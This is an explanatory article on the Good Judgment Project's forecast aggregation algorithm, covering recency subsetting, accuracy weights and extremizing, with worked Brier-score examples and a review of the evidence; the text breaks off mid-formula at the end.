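# The Good Judgment Project's aggregation algorithm: weighting, decay and extremizing

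## What problem did the algorithm solve, and how does it work?

The Good Judgment Project's aggregation algorithm combines many people's probability estimates for an event into a single probability. It keeps the most recent forecasts, averages them with extra weight on people who have forecast well before, and then moves the average further from 50%. The project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, developed the algorithm for a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

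### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence community's research agency, sponsored the tournament through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five research groups entered. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes all five as university-based, though IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists only two universities among its five prime contractors. Each group recruited its own volunteers, chose how to question them and combine their answers, and sent its forecasts to an independent evaluator every day.

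The questions were about specific events with deadlines, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 or whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) counts 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions in the tournament's four seasons, which lasted about nine months each. The median question stayed open for 82 days, and forecasters could revise their estimates as often as they liked until a question closed.

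IARPA measured the groups against a simple benchmark, the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the objective was to beat the state of the art by more than 50%. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reports that the accuracy targets rose each year and that the Good Judgment Project had reached the final year's target by the end of the first year. IARPA kept only this group after the second year.

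Accounts of the winning margin differ slightly. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the control group's average by 60% and the other teams by 40%, and that its best algorithms were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The government case study reports a margin of about 70% over the benchmark after two years. Neither source shows how it calculated its figure, so "60 to 70%" is about as precise as one can be. The algorithm didn't produce the whole margin, since the project also recruited, trained and organised its forecasters differently.

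In *The Good Judgment Project*, an early report from inside the team, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) note that many earlier studies had found the plain average of forecasts extremely hard to beat. But in a tournament with daily scoring, the average had obvious weaknesses. It gave a month-old forecast the same weight as one made that morning, and a careless volunteer the same weight as an excellent one. It also tended to be too close to 50%.

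### Odds, log-odds and the Brier score

Much of the algorithm is easier to follow in odds than in probabilities. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4, and 0.2 gives odds of 0.25. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds: 1.386 for a probability of 0.8, −1.386 for 0.2, and 0 for 0.5. Log-odds approach infinity as the probability nears 1 and negative infinity as it nears 0, so the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is much larger in log-odds than the step from 0.50 to 0.51.

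The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The version that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues use adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 if it does not. Scores range from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

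Other papers count only one of the two errors, which gives a scale from 0 to 1 on which a 50% forecast scores 0.25. For yes/no questions, these scores are half those on the two-error scale, so percentage improvements are the same on both. Anyone comparing scores between papers has to check which scale each one uses. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), project leaders Mellers and Tetlock and their colleagues write out the two-error formula for a 60% forecast that comes true but give the answer as 0.16 instead of 0.32.

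For questions with several ordered answers, such as ranges for an interest rate, the project used a variant of the Brier score that penalizes near misses less than distant ones. Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) give the formula in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*. In effect, it splits the ordered answers between each neighbouring pair, scores each split as a yes/no question and averages the scores. If the highest of three answers turns out to be correct, full confidence in the middle one scores 1 and full confidence in the lowest scores 2. The ordinary Brier score would be 2 for both.

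A question's final score was the average of its daily scores, and each question counted equally. So a group gained as much from being right on the first day of a question as on the last, and it needed a sensible forecast every day, even if its volunteers hadn't logged in.

### Step one: keep the recent forecasts

Most events become easier to predict as they approach, so old forecasts are less accurate than new ones. Ungar and colleagues rejected the simplest remedy, averaging only the current day's forecasts, because on some days too few people made forecasts.

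In the first season, the project used exponential decay, which keeps every forecast in the pool but gives it less weight as it ages. A time constant of a couple of days worked best in most of its tests. With a constant of two days, a two-day-old forecast has 37% of the weight of a new one, and a week-old forecast has 3%.

The later version that Atanasov and colleagues describe uses a blunter method called temporal subsetting. It keeps only forecasts from the days that contain the most recent k% of forecasts on a question, and it doesn't weight them by age. Because k is a share of the forecasts, the window shortens when news prompts many updates and lengthens in quiet periods. It also lengthens as a question ages. If forecasts arrive at a steady rate and k is 20%, the window on day 100 covers the last 20 days, so older forecasts count for much longer than they would under a two-day decay.

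### Step two: weight the forecasters

The algorithm then takes a weighted average of the remaining forecasts. A person's past accuracy affects their weight most. The weights also depend on how often the person updates, how much time they spend on the platform, and how they scored on tests of intelligence and political knowledge before the tournament, but Atanasov and colleagues say these other factors were of secondary importance.

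Forecasters chose their own questions, some of which were easy, so raw Brier scores would be a poor measure of accuracy. The project therefore standardised the scores. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, rebuilt a version of the algorithm on 694,442 forecasts from all four seasons. This version compares each forecast's score with other people's scores on the same question and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those scores, so forecasters gain no advantage by picking easy questions. It also counts only questions that had already resolved when the forecast was made, so the weights use only information available at the time. Newcomers' forecasts are included without an accuracy weight.

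Martin's formula for the weight of a forecast is

w = c^γ × f^δ

where c is the forecaster's accuracy score, f is how often they have updated on the question, and the exponents γ and δ set how much each matters. Martin rescales c and f to run from 0.1 to 1 and sets both exponents to 1. The least accurate forecaster then has a tenth of the weight of the most accurate one who updates equally often. With γ = 2 it would be a hundredth.

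Putting the first two steps together gives the pooled probability

p̄ = Σ dᵢwᵢpᵢ / Σ dᵢwᵢ

where pᵢ is an individual forecast, wᵢ its weight, and dᵢ is 1 inside the recency window and 0 outside it. (Under exponential decay, dᵢ would be a fraction that falls with age.) Since the formula averages the probabilities themselves, the result is a mean pool. The alternative is a logit pool, which converts each forecast to log-odds, averages those, and converts the average back to a probability.

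### Step three: extremize

The last step moves the pooled probability away from 0.5:

p̂ = p̄^a / (p̄^a + (1 − p̄)^a)

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Dividing p̂ by 1 − p̂ cancels the denominator and leaves (p̄/(1 − p̄))^a, so the new odds are the old odds raised to the power a. The new log-odds are therefore a times the old log-odds. An a above 1 pushes the forecast towards 0 or 1, an a below 1 pulls it towards 0.5, and an a of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. A forecast of exactly 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 0.5 for any value of a.

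The table shows what this does at the two strengths the project used in its last season.

| Pooled probability | Odds | Log-odds | After a = 1.32 | After a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.631 | 0.648 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.847 | 0.754 | 0.781 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.386 | 0.862 | 0.889 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 2.197 | 0.948 | 0.964 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.595 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

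These adjustments are moderate. The government case study gives the example of an average of 70% becoming 90%, which would take an exponent of about 2.6. The project made even stronger adjustments in its first season. Ungar and colleagues report a strength of 3 to 4 for their transformation, where 1 again means no change.

Extremizing needs a small adjustment for questions with more than two possible answers, because 0.5 is no longer the neutral forecast. With four possible answers, a forecaster who knows nothing would give each a probability of 0.25. The version that Huang and colleagues use pushes forecasts away from that even split.

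### How the project set the numbers

At the start of each season, the project refitted these settings on the data from all previous seasons, choosing the values that made the pooled forecasts most accurate. It used elastic net regularisation, which penalises large coefficients to reduce the risk of fitting noise. It fitted the recency window first, then the weights, then the exponent, a. Because a was fitted last, it reflects the correction the pool still needed after the first two steps, so a different crowd or window may need a different value.

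For Season 4, the final season, Atanasov and colleagues report separate settings for ordinary teams and teams of superforecasters. The project used the term "superforecasters" for people who had finished a season in the top 2% of their group.

| Season 4 setting | Ordinary teams (430 people) | Superforecaster teams (139 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of most recent forecasts kept (k) | 20% | 73% in the mean pool, 53% in the logit pool |
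| Weight of the most accurate forecaster, relative to the median one | about 16 times | about 13 times |
| Exponent (a) | 1.5 | 1.32 |

The weighting was steep enough that, in an ordinary team poll, the best forecaster counted for as much as sixteen people of middling accuracy. The gap in k is also large, and Atanasov and colleagues do not explain it. One plausible reason is that a crowd a third of the size would have too few forecasts left if it dropped four fifths of them. Another is that superforecasters' older forecasts were still good enough to keep.

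Because the project fitted these values on Seasons 1 to 3, its Season 4 scores are a fair test of them.

### A family of algorithms

People often describe the Good Judgment algorithm as a single formula that averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a constant. The project's leaders have encouraged this description. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues write that the most successful rule took "the geometric mean of the log odds" and applied an estimated exponent. This can't be literally true, because log-odds are often negative and a geometric mean needs positive numbers. They presumably mean the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds.

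That formula was one of several. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, another account from the project's side, describes how the project started with plain means and medians and how its algorithms grew more complex and more extreme over the years. The logit pool goes back to *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which derived a one-parameter formula from a model of how experts estimate probabilities and tested it on 69 geopolitical events with more than 1,300 forecasters.

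The main published version instead averages probabilities first and extremizes afterwards. It comes from *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper that compared forecasting polls with prediction markets. Atanasov and colleagues used this version for their main Season 4 results, adding test scores and time on the platform to the weights, and kept the logit pool as a check.

This is also the version that others have copied. Martin's reconstruction is a mean pool, and so is the baseline that Huang and colleagues tried to beat. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes the same method with k set to 30%. Participants in that project saw only a simple average of the recent forecasts, because the organisers did not want to show them the fully processed forecast while they were still deciding on their own.

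On the 136 questions of Season 4, the superforecasters' mean pool and logit pool were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.156 and 0.157 on the 0–2 scale. Each pool had its own fitted window, however, so the result does not show that one can swap the averaging step without changing anything else.

In a logit pool, a single forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds and would outweigh all the others, so an implementation has to trim such forecasts first. Martin, who trims even for a mean pool, replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%.

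### A worked example

Suppose a yes/no question has twenty forecasts and k is 20%. The algorithm keeps the latest four: 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90. It gives them weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, based on the forecasters' records.

The weighted mean is (4 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 8 = 5.9 / 8 = 0.7375. This is slightly lower than the unweighted mean of 0.75 because the best forecaster, who has the most weight, said 0.70. The odds are 0.7375 / 0.2625 = 2.81. Raising them to the power 1.5 gives 4.71, which converts back to a probability of 0.825.

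For the logit pool, the four log-odds are 0.847, 1.386, 0.405 and 2.197, and their weighted average is 1.096. This is a probability of 0.749, slightly higher than the mean pool's result because the 0.90 forecast lies further out on the log-odds scale. Multiplying 1.096 by 1.5 gives 1.643, which is a probability of 0.838.

The order of operations matters in the mean pool. Extremizing the four forecasts individually and then averaging them gives 0.814, while averaging first gives 0.825. Ungar and colleagues tried both orders on the project's early data and found that averaging first worked much better. The order makes no difference in the logit pool, because multiplying every log-odds value by 1.5 and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then multiplying.

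The final push from 0.738 to 0.825 improves the average Brier score only if events with a pooled forecast of 0.738 happen more than about 78% of the time. If the event happens, the push improves the score from 0.138 to 0.061. If it does not, the score worsens from 1.088 to 1.361, a loss more than three times the size of the gain.

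## How much accuracy did each step add?

In the tournament's final season, the full algorithm's Brier score was 11% lower than a simple average's for ordinary teams and 6% lower for superforecasters. Atanasov and colleagues, who report the underlying scores, don't show how much of the gain came from each of recency, weighting and extremizing. Earlier, rougher tests do, and they suggest that extremizing helped most.

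### The first comparison of the steps

Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 forecasters to twelve conditions. These combined three training options (none, probability or scenario analysis) with four ways of working: alone, alone while seeing other people's forecasts, in a prediction market, or in a team of 15 to 20 people who explained their forecasts to each other. The researchers then pooled the forecasts from the three non-market groups, first with a plain average, then with each step added separately, and finally with all three steps together.

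Extremizing, at a strength of 3 to 4, reduced the error most. Exponential decay came next, and weighting the forecasters helped least. The paper gives this ranking but not the scores.

The low rank for weighting is weak evidence about the later algorithm, because the 2012 weights came from tests of intelligence, personality, numeracy and political knowledge, whereas the later weights relied mainly on past accuracy. Self-rated expertise was also of little use, because people were poor at judging how much they knew compared with others.

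Extremizing's high rank probably somewhat overstates its benefit. The team chose the strength of the adjustment after analysing its forecasts, and the paper doesn't mention testing it on held-out questions. By Season 4, the fitted exponent for ordinary teams was only 1.5. Taking the median forecast, which requires no fitted exponent, came a close second to averaging and then extremizing.

### Testing on held-out questions

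The logit pool from Satopää and colleagues beat several widely used pooling methods on the 69 events in their study, and it has little room to overfit because it has only one parameter.

Later the same year, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) reported a stricter test with more questions in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*. They used 166 yes/no questions from September 2011 to May 2013, with forecasts from 2,365 people. They split the questions into ten groups, fitted each method on nine and scored it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The pooled forecast for each day used only forecasts made by then.

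The table gives some of the results on the 0–1 Brier scale. The first column of scores weights every question equally, as the tournament did. The second weights every day equally, so questions that were open longer count for more.

| Method | Average by question | Average by day |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 0.102 | 0.111 |
| Moving average, then a fitted extremizing curve | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| Moving logit pool with fitted biases | 0.090 | 0.102 |
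| Time-series model without recalibration | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Full time-series model | 0.082 | 0.096 |

The moving average already deals with recency, since it blends each day's forecasts with the previous day's pooled forecast. It also weights people by their self-rated expertise. Adding the extremizing curve lowers the score by 11%, which is about as close as these papers come to isolating that step in a poll. (The curve is slightly more flexible than the project's formula, because it can also shift forecasts towards "yes" or "no".)

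The time-series model instead accounts for recency by treating the crowd's underlying belief as an unobserved quantity, measured in log-odds, that drifts over time and jumps when circumstances change. Each forecast is a noisy reading of that belief, with a bias that depends on the forecaster's self-reported expertise.

For each question, the model estimates how much forecasters disagree and how fast the underlying belief is moving. It averages over a longer period when the belief is stable and the forecasts are noisy, and follows the latest forecasts more closely when the belief is moving quickly. For example, the estimated volatility was about seven times as high on the question of whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expanded bailout fund as on a question about Japan's Nikkei share index. A fixed decay rate would discount older forecasts equally on both questions.

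A final calibration step divides the log-odds by a constant fitted on the training questions, which is the same as extremizing when the constant is below 1. The model without any bias correction scored 0.089 and the full model scored 0.082, a further improvement of 8%.

Extremizing can go too far. A variant that estimated the extremizing constant jointly with the underlying belief was well calibrated on the training questions but overconfident on new ones. It still had the best score on questions that lasted 30 days or less, which generally involved so little uncertainty that overconfidence helped.

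The differences between methods in the table are not very reliable. The paper lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.16 beside the question averages and calls them standard errors, but their size only makes sense if they are standard deviations across questions. The standard error of each average would then be about 0.01, roughly the size of the differences between methods. All the methods were scored on the same questions, so these differences are probably more reliable than this suggests, but the paper doesn't test them. The training groups also included questions that resolved after the test questions, an advantage no live forecaster would have.

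### Polls against markets

The 2017 paper *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* tested the steps together. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. They forecast 261 events over two seasons.

In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers applied decay, accuracy weights and recalibration. The polls' advantage was largest at the beginning of long questions.

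The market in that study was a fairly weak benchmark, though. It was a continuous double auction, in which traders can only deal with one another, so prices may respond slowly when few people are trading. In Season 3 the project randomly assigned traders to either this kind of auction or a market with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. Atanasov and colleagues report that the automated market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 against 0.245 for the auction on the 0–2 scale. The auction did especially badly soon after a question opened, when the polls also had their biggest lead.

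In Season 4, the ordinary teams' fully processed polls scored 0.203 and an automated market scored 0.215. The difference between polls and markets was not statistically significant across ordinary forecasters and superforecasters together.

It may not be necessary to choose between polls and markets. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining traders' stated probabilities with market prices was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone. The traders evidently knew things that the prices did not reflect.

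### The final season

Season 4 gives the best estimate of what the whole algorithm added, because the project had fitted the algorithm's settings on earlier seasons. The simple average uses only each person's latest forecast, so it already discards forecasts that people have replaced. All scores are on the 0–2 scale.

| Crowd | Simple average | Full algorithm | Automated market |
|---|---|---|---|
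| Ordinary forecasters | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.215 |
| Superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.173 |

Using superforecasters improved accuracy much more than using the algorithm did. With a simple average, switching from the ordinary crowd to superforecasters lowered the score by 27%. A simple average of superforecasters also beat the full algorithm applied to the ordinary crowd, by 18% on these scores (the paper's figure is 15%).

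The superforecasters also kept their advantage with far fewer people. Atanasov and colleagues repeatedly drew two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, and averaged their forecasts without weighting or extremizing. The average score was 0.176, and every pair they drew beat the fully processed forecasts of 430 ordinary forecasters.

The superforecasters' advantage can't be attributed to talent alone, because they worked in teams with each other and were unusually active, answering more than 70% of the questions on average and making more than five forecasts on each. The project also picked them for their past accuracy, so using only their forecasts is an extreme form of weighting that gives everyone else a weight of zero.

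Atanasov and colleagues also split the scores into calibration and discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. After processing, the two crowds had almost identical calibration errors, 0.008 for the ordinary teams and 0.009 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' whole advantage came from better discrimination. Extremizing can't produce that advantage, because it moves forecasts closer to 0 or 1 without changing their order.

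The cleanest test of extremizing by itself comes from the superforecasters' market, because its price involved no recency window or accuracy weights. Raising the odds to the power 1.32, the exponent from the superforecaster polls, lowered the score from 0.173 to 0.161, a 7% improvement. The same exponent had also worked best on the previous season's market prices, so this was a fair test. The best exponent in hindsight, 1.75, would only have lowered the score to 0.158.

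That gain of 0.012 is slightly larger than the 0.010 gained by applying all three steps to the superforecasters' polls. Extremizing may therefore account for most of the algorithm's benefit with superforecasters, although the two gains are measured from different baselines, a market price and a poll average. Extremizing also made the market's scores vary more across questions, raising their standard deviation from 0.242 to 0.273.

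### How well does past accuracy predict future accuracy?

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy can help only if good forecasters stay good. Atanasov and colleagues ranked ordinary forecasters within each season. Among people who took part in two consecutive seasons, the correlation between their rankings was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can greatly raise or lower a forecaster's ranking for the season.

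A correlation of 0.38 means that one season's ranking explains only about 14% of the variation in the next season's. The figure for the whole crowd is probably higher, because the analysis left out everyone who had become a superforecaster, which removed many of the most consistent forecasters. Past accuracy is still a noisy guide to future accuracy, particularly early in a season, when a newcomer has few resolved questions.

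The project also tested another kind of weight, proposed by David Budescu and Eva Chen, that measures how much a person improves the crowd's forecast. A person's contribution to a resolved question is how much better the crowd scores with them than without them. People with a negative average contribution get no weight, and everyone else gets weight in proportion to their average. Someone who is often right when the crowd is wrong would therefore get much more weight than an accurate forecaster who always agrees with the crowd.

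*Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues) compares this method with an unweighted mean and with ordinary track-record weights. Its scale gives a perfect forecast 100 and a 50% forecast 75. The table shows four of the paper's eight groups.

| Group | Unweighted mean | Track-record weights | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, untrained individuals | 87.98 | 90.69 | 94.08 |
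| 2012–13, trained teams | 93.12 | 95.20 | 97.23 |
| 2013–14, untrained individuals | 89.82 | 91.83 | 93.67 |
| 2013–14, teams with coaches | 95.13 | 95.09 | 95.67 |

In these figures, ordinary accuracy weights without the other steps removed 23% of the unweighted mean's error for untrained individuals in the first year and 20% in the second. The benefit was less consistent for teams. The weights removed 30% of the error for trained teams in the first year, but coached teams did very slightly worse with them than without them in the second, possibly because team members had by then shared most of what they knew, which left less to gain from giving the best forecasters more weight.

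Contribution weights gave the most accurate forecasts in every group, but their advantage also shrank. Their error was 27% to 53% lower than that of track-record weights in the first year, and 2% to 23% lower in the second.

The comparison included no extremizing, so it doesn't show that contribution weights would improve the full algorithm. If a crowd's average is too close to 50%, people who make bolder forecasts in the right direction will tend to have high contributions. Giving them more weight would move the average away from 50%, as extremizing does, so the two gains probably overlap.

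### One team and one tournament

Nearly all of these results come from members of the winning team and from the same pool of questions. The 166 questions in the time-series paper come from the first two seasons, and the 261 events in the 2017 paper match the number of questions in the second and third seasons. The analyses overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. The evidence for the tournament victory is stronger because an outside evaluator scored the daily forecasts.

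Teams also had many chances to pick a good algorithm by luck. Cross, Ramos and colleagues (2018) write in *Robust forecast aggregation* that each team had at least ten algorithms under development and ranked them every year on about 130 questions. The paper's own algorithm, which used a form of regression designed to resist outliers, finished just behind a variation of logistic regression.

With so many candidates and so few questions, the winner's score will partly reflect luck. For scale, the estimated 0.045 advantage of superforecasters over ordinary forecasters in Season 4 has a standard error of 0.010. Two algorithms using the same forecasts make similar mistakes, so smaller differences between them can be real, but the 0.001 difference between the superforecasters' mean pool and logit pool is too small to interpret. The full algorithm's gains over the simple average are larger, at 0.025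 and 0.010, though Atanasov and colleagues give no significance test for them.

### A flaw in the scoring rule

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that some of the benefit of extremizing could come from how the project scored its questions. A proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score is proper for a single forecast, but averaging it over the days a question is open can make it improper.

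Averaging scores over a question's life can reward exaggerated forecasts when an event would close the question early. Suppose there is a 60% chance that something happens in the first half of a question's life, and no chance after that. If it happens, the early forecasts make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they are averaged with a second half in which everyone forecasts 0% and scores perfectly. On the 0–1 scale, where lower is better, an honest early forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.168, while a forecast of 75% scores 0.150. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest forecast would have the better expected score, 0.240 compared with 0.2625.

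An algorithm that the team tuned to minimise this score could have ended up exploiting the flaw. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem with IARPA during the tournament and that other participants had voted against fixing it. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the extremizing results is small.

One good reason to agree with them is that the flaw rewards higher probabilities for events that would end a question early, whether or not those probabilities are more extreme. In another of their examples, someone who believes that such an event has a 10% chance should report 74%, but extremizing would move the forecast below 10%. The flaw favours extremizing only when the event is already more likely than not.

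The other reason comes from the time-series paper, in which Satopää and colleagues fitted their methods by adding up scores over all days. The "average by day" column in their results counts every day equally, so a question that ends early doesn't give its first few days extra weight, and the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears. The extremizing curve still improves the moving average's score on this measure, from 0.111 to 0.104. The gain is 6% instead of 11%, which could mean that the flaw inflates the usual figure, or just that extremizing helps less on long questions.

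### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about the project is that its superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts who had access to classified information by about 30%. Project members have repeated it in print. The forum post *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traces it to a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the project's forecasts with prices in a prediction market for intelligence analysts.

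The study supports a narrower claim, because the forecasts that won by 30% came from a pool of the project's survey forecasters, most of whom were not superforecasters. The pool used a version of the algorithm with all three steps. Good Judgment Inc later confirmed that no pool in the study consisted only of superforecasters.

Goldstein and colleagues also picked this algorithm as the best of about twenty after seeing the results. Choosing this way would normally exaggerate its lead, but they replied that several other project methods came within 2% of it, so the choice probably didn't matter much.

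The 30% lead depended heavily on how the study combined the forecasts. In a like-for-like comparison, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Only the processed polls were clearly more accurate. Nobody ran the analysts' individual probabilities through the same algorithm, so the study can't show how much of the lead would have remained if both sides had used it.

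## Why does extremizing help, and when does it do harm?

Extremizing adds no information to a pooled forecast, so it can help only if averages tend to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes this tendency to random errors near the ends of the probability scale, which pull an average towards 50%, and to people avoiding confident forecasts when they know they are missing information.

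### Errors near the ends of the scale

Probabilities stop at 1, so someone who should say 0.9 has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Suppose three people forecast an event whose probability, given their shared evidence, is 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1). One gets the odds right, one makes them four times too high and one makes them four times too low, so their forecasts are 0.900, 0.973 and 0.692. The two errors are equally large in log-odds, but the mean forecast is 0.855. Extremizing the mean with an exponent of 1.24 would bring it back to 0.9.

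The median of the three forecasts is 0.9. The logit pool is also 0.9, because the errors cancel. This depends on the errors being symmetric in log-odds, which may be why Baron and colleagues write only that the mean log-odds "arguably" escape the problem.

### Missing information

A sensible forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence will stay fairly close to 50%. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence pointing the same way, their combined evidence is much stronger than any one person's. But the average of their forecasts is no further from 50% than the forecasts themselves. The median and the logit pool are too close to 50% for the same reason.

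Errors near the ends of the scale distort the mean but not the median, so comparing them can help separate the two effects. In the project's first tests, the plain median did almost as well as an extremized mean, which suggests that the shape of the scale explained a good part of the early gains from extremizing.

### Overconfident people, underconfident averages

The project's forecasters were slightly overconfident, as people usually are, so it may seem odd to make their forecasts more extreme. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people over three seasons and found overconfidence of 3% overall and 1% among people who had both training and a team.

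An average forecast can easily be underconfident even when each forecaster is overconfident. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and three people each receive an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. Each puts 75% on the outcome their clue favours, so each is overconfident by five points. When all three agree, their average is 75%, but three matching clues justify 93%. When they split two to one, the average for the majority's side is 58%, but the clues justify 70%. The average is too cautious in both cases. But if each person said 95% instead of 75%, their average when all three agreed would be too extreme even before extremizing.

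Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove more generally that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident if it gives weight to at least two that differ. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing gives the base rate every time, and one who knows more gives forecasts that vary more from question to question. A pooled forecast that used everyone's information should therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed person's forecasts. Averaging can cancel errors, but it reduces variation, so it can't combine everyone's information in this sense.

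### How much information do the forecasters share?

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Every bias is equally likely at first, and two experts each see one flip land heads. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will land heads. If they watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the right pooled forecast, so a = 1. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right forecast is 3/4. Going from odds of 2 to odds of 3 takes an exponent of a = 1.58.

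The experts report the same two numbers in both cases, so nobody could choose the right exponent from the forecasts alone.

How much extremizing helps also depends on the kind of question. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give the example of a coin drawn at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. An expert who sees the coin land heads once should give a probability of 2/3 that it is two-headed. If two experts each see a different flip land heads, their combined evidence supports a probability of 4/5. Extremizing their average forecast of 2/3 to 4/5 takes an exponent of 2.

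Their general model treats the evidence on a question as many small pieces, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and states the correct probability given that sum. The ideal pooled forecast is the one a person who had all the forecasters' pieces would make.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar then calculate how far the average forecast must move to reach this ideal. They measure forecasts in probits, which are similar to log-odds but come from the normal distribution. For two forecasters who each hold 30% of the evidence, their formula gives a median multiplier of 1 if their evidence is the same, 1.5 if half of it overlaps and 2.6 if none does.

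The multiplier varies between questions, and it is negative when the combined evidence points the opposite way from the average. But its median is above 1 whenever the forecasters hold different amounts of evidence, so a small push outwards is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it. The theorem assumes that all the forecasters are calibrated, that the event has a prior probability of 50% and that the evidence follows a normal distribution. It applies to an average of probits, whereas the project's main algorithm averages probabilities. It also covers only how often a small push helps, and doesn't guarantee that a large one will improve the average score.

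The tournament data broadly fit this account. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, heavy extremizing worked best for a large crowd of people working independently. Teams of 15 needed less because their members shared information and each team had less information in total than the crowd. The paper calls extremizing "completely unnecessary" for superforecaster teams, who widely shared and discussed what they knew.

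That seems too strong, given that extremizing with an exponent of 1.32 made the superforecasters' market prices 7% more accurate in the final season. Even if superforecasters had shared all their information, the mean of their forecasts could still have needed extremizing to correct for random errors near 0% and 100%.

Satopää and colleagues report that forecasts from people who rated themselves as more expert needed less extremizing, an effect similar to that of teamwork. This may be because well-informed people can hardly avoid sharing evidence. If two people each hold 80% of the evidence, they must share at least three quarters of what each one holds.

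### What different aggregators improve

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues looked for these effects in the tournament data. Their Bias-Information-Noise model attributes forecasting error to three sources: bias, a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low; noise, random variation unrelated to the outcome; and missing information. They fitted the model to yes/no questions that were open for at most 180 days.

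For untrained individuals forecasting 30 days before a question resolved, simple averaging reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 on the 0–1 scale, but it also added bias and discarded information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Larger crowds did not remove the bias towards 50%. Averaging probits instead of probabilities removed almost all of it, as Baron and colleagues' account of the scale would predict, but still did not combine the separate information that people held.

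A more complex Bayesian aggregator improved all three parts. It typically extremizes the probit average, and does so more strongly for larger crowds. About half of its gain came from reducing noise. When a question still had a long time to run, most of the rest came from reducing bias. Closer to the end, combining information mattered more, probably because news had come out that only the attentive forecasters had noticed. Using a single exponent for a question's whole life may therefore be a compromise.

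The same aggregator was less accurate than the plain probit average when almost everyone in the crowd belonged to one team. It always treats some disagreement as the result of different information, but disagreements between teammates were probably almost all noise. This supports the overlap theory more directly than the fitted exponents do, because a method that treats people's information as separate lost accuracy when they had already shared it.

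### The break-even point

Whether a push pays off depends on how often the events in question happen. If events with a given pooled forecast happen with frequency π, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score, on the 0–1 scale, of

π(1 − π) + (q − π)²

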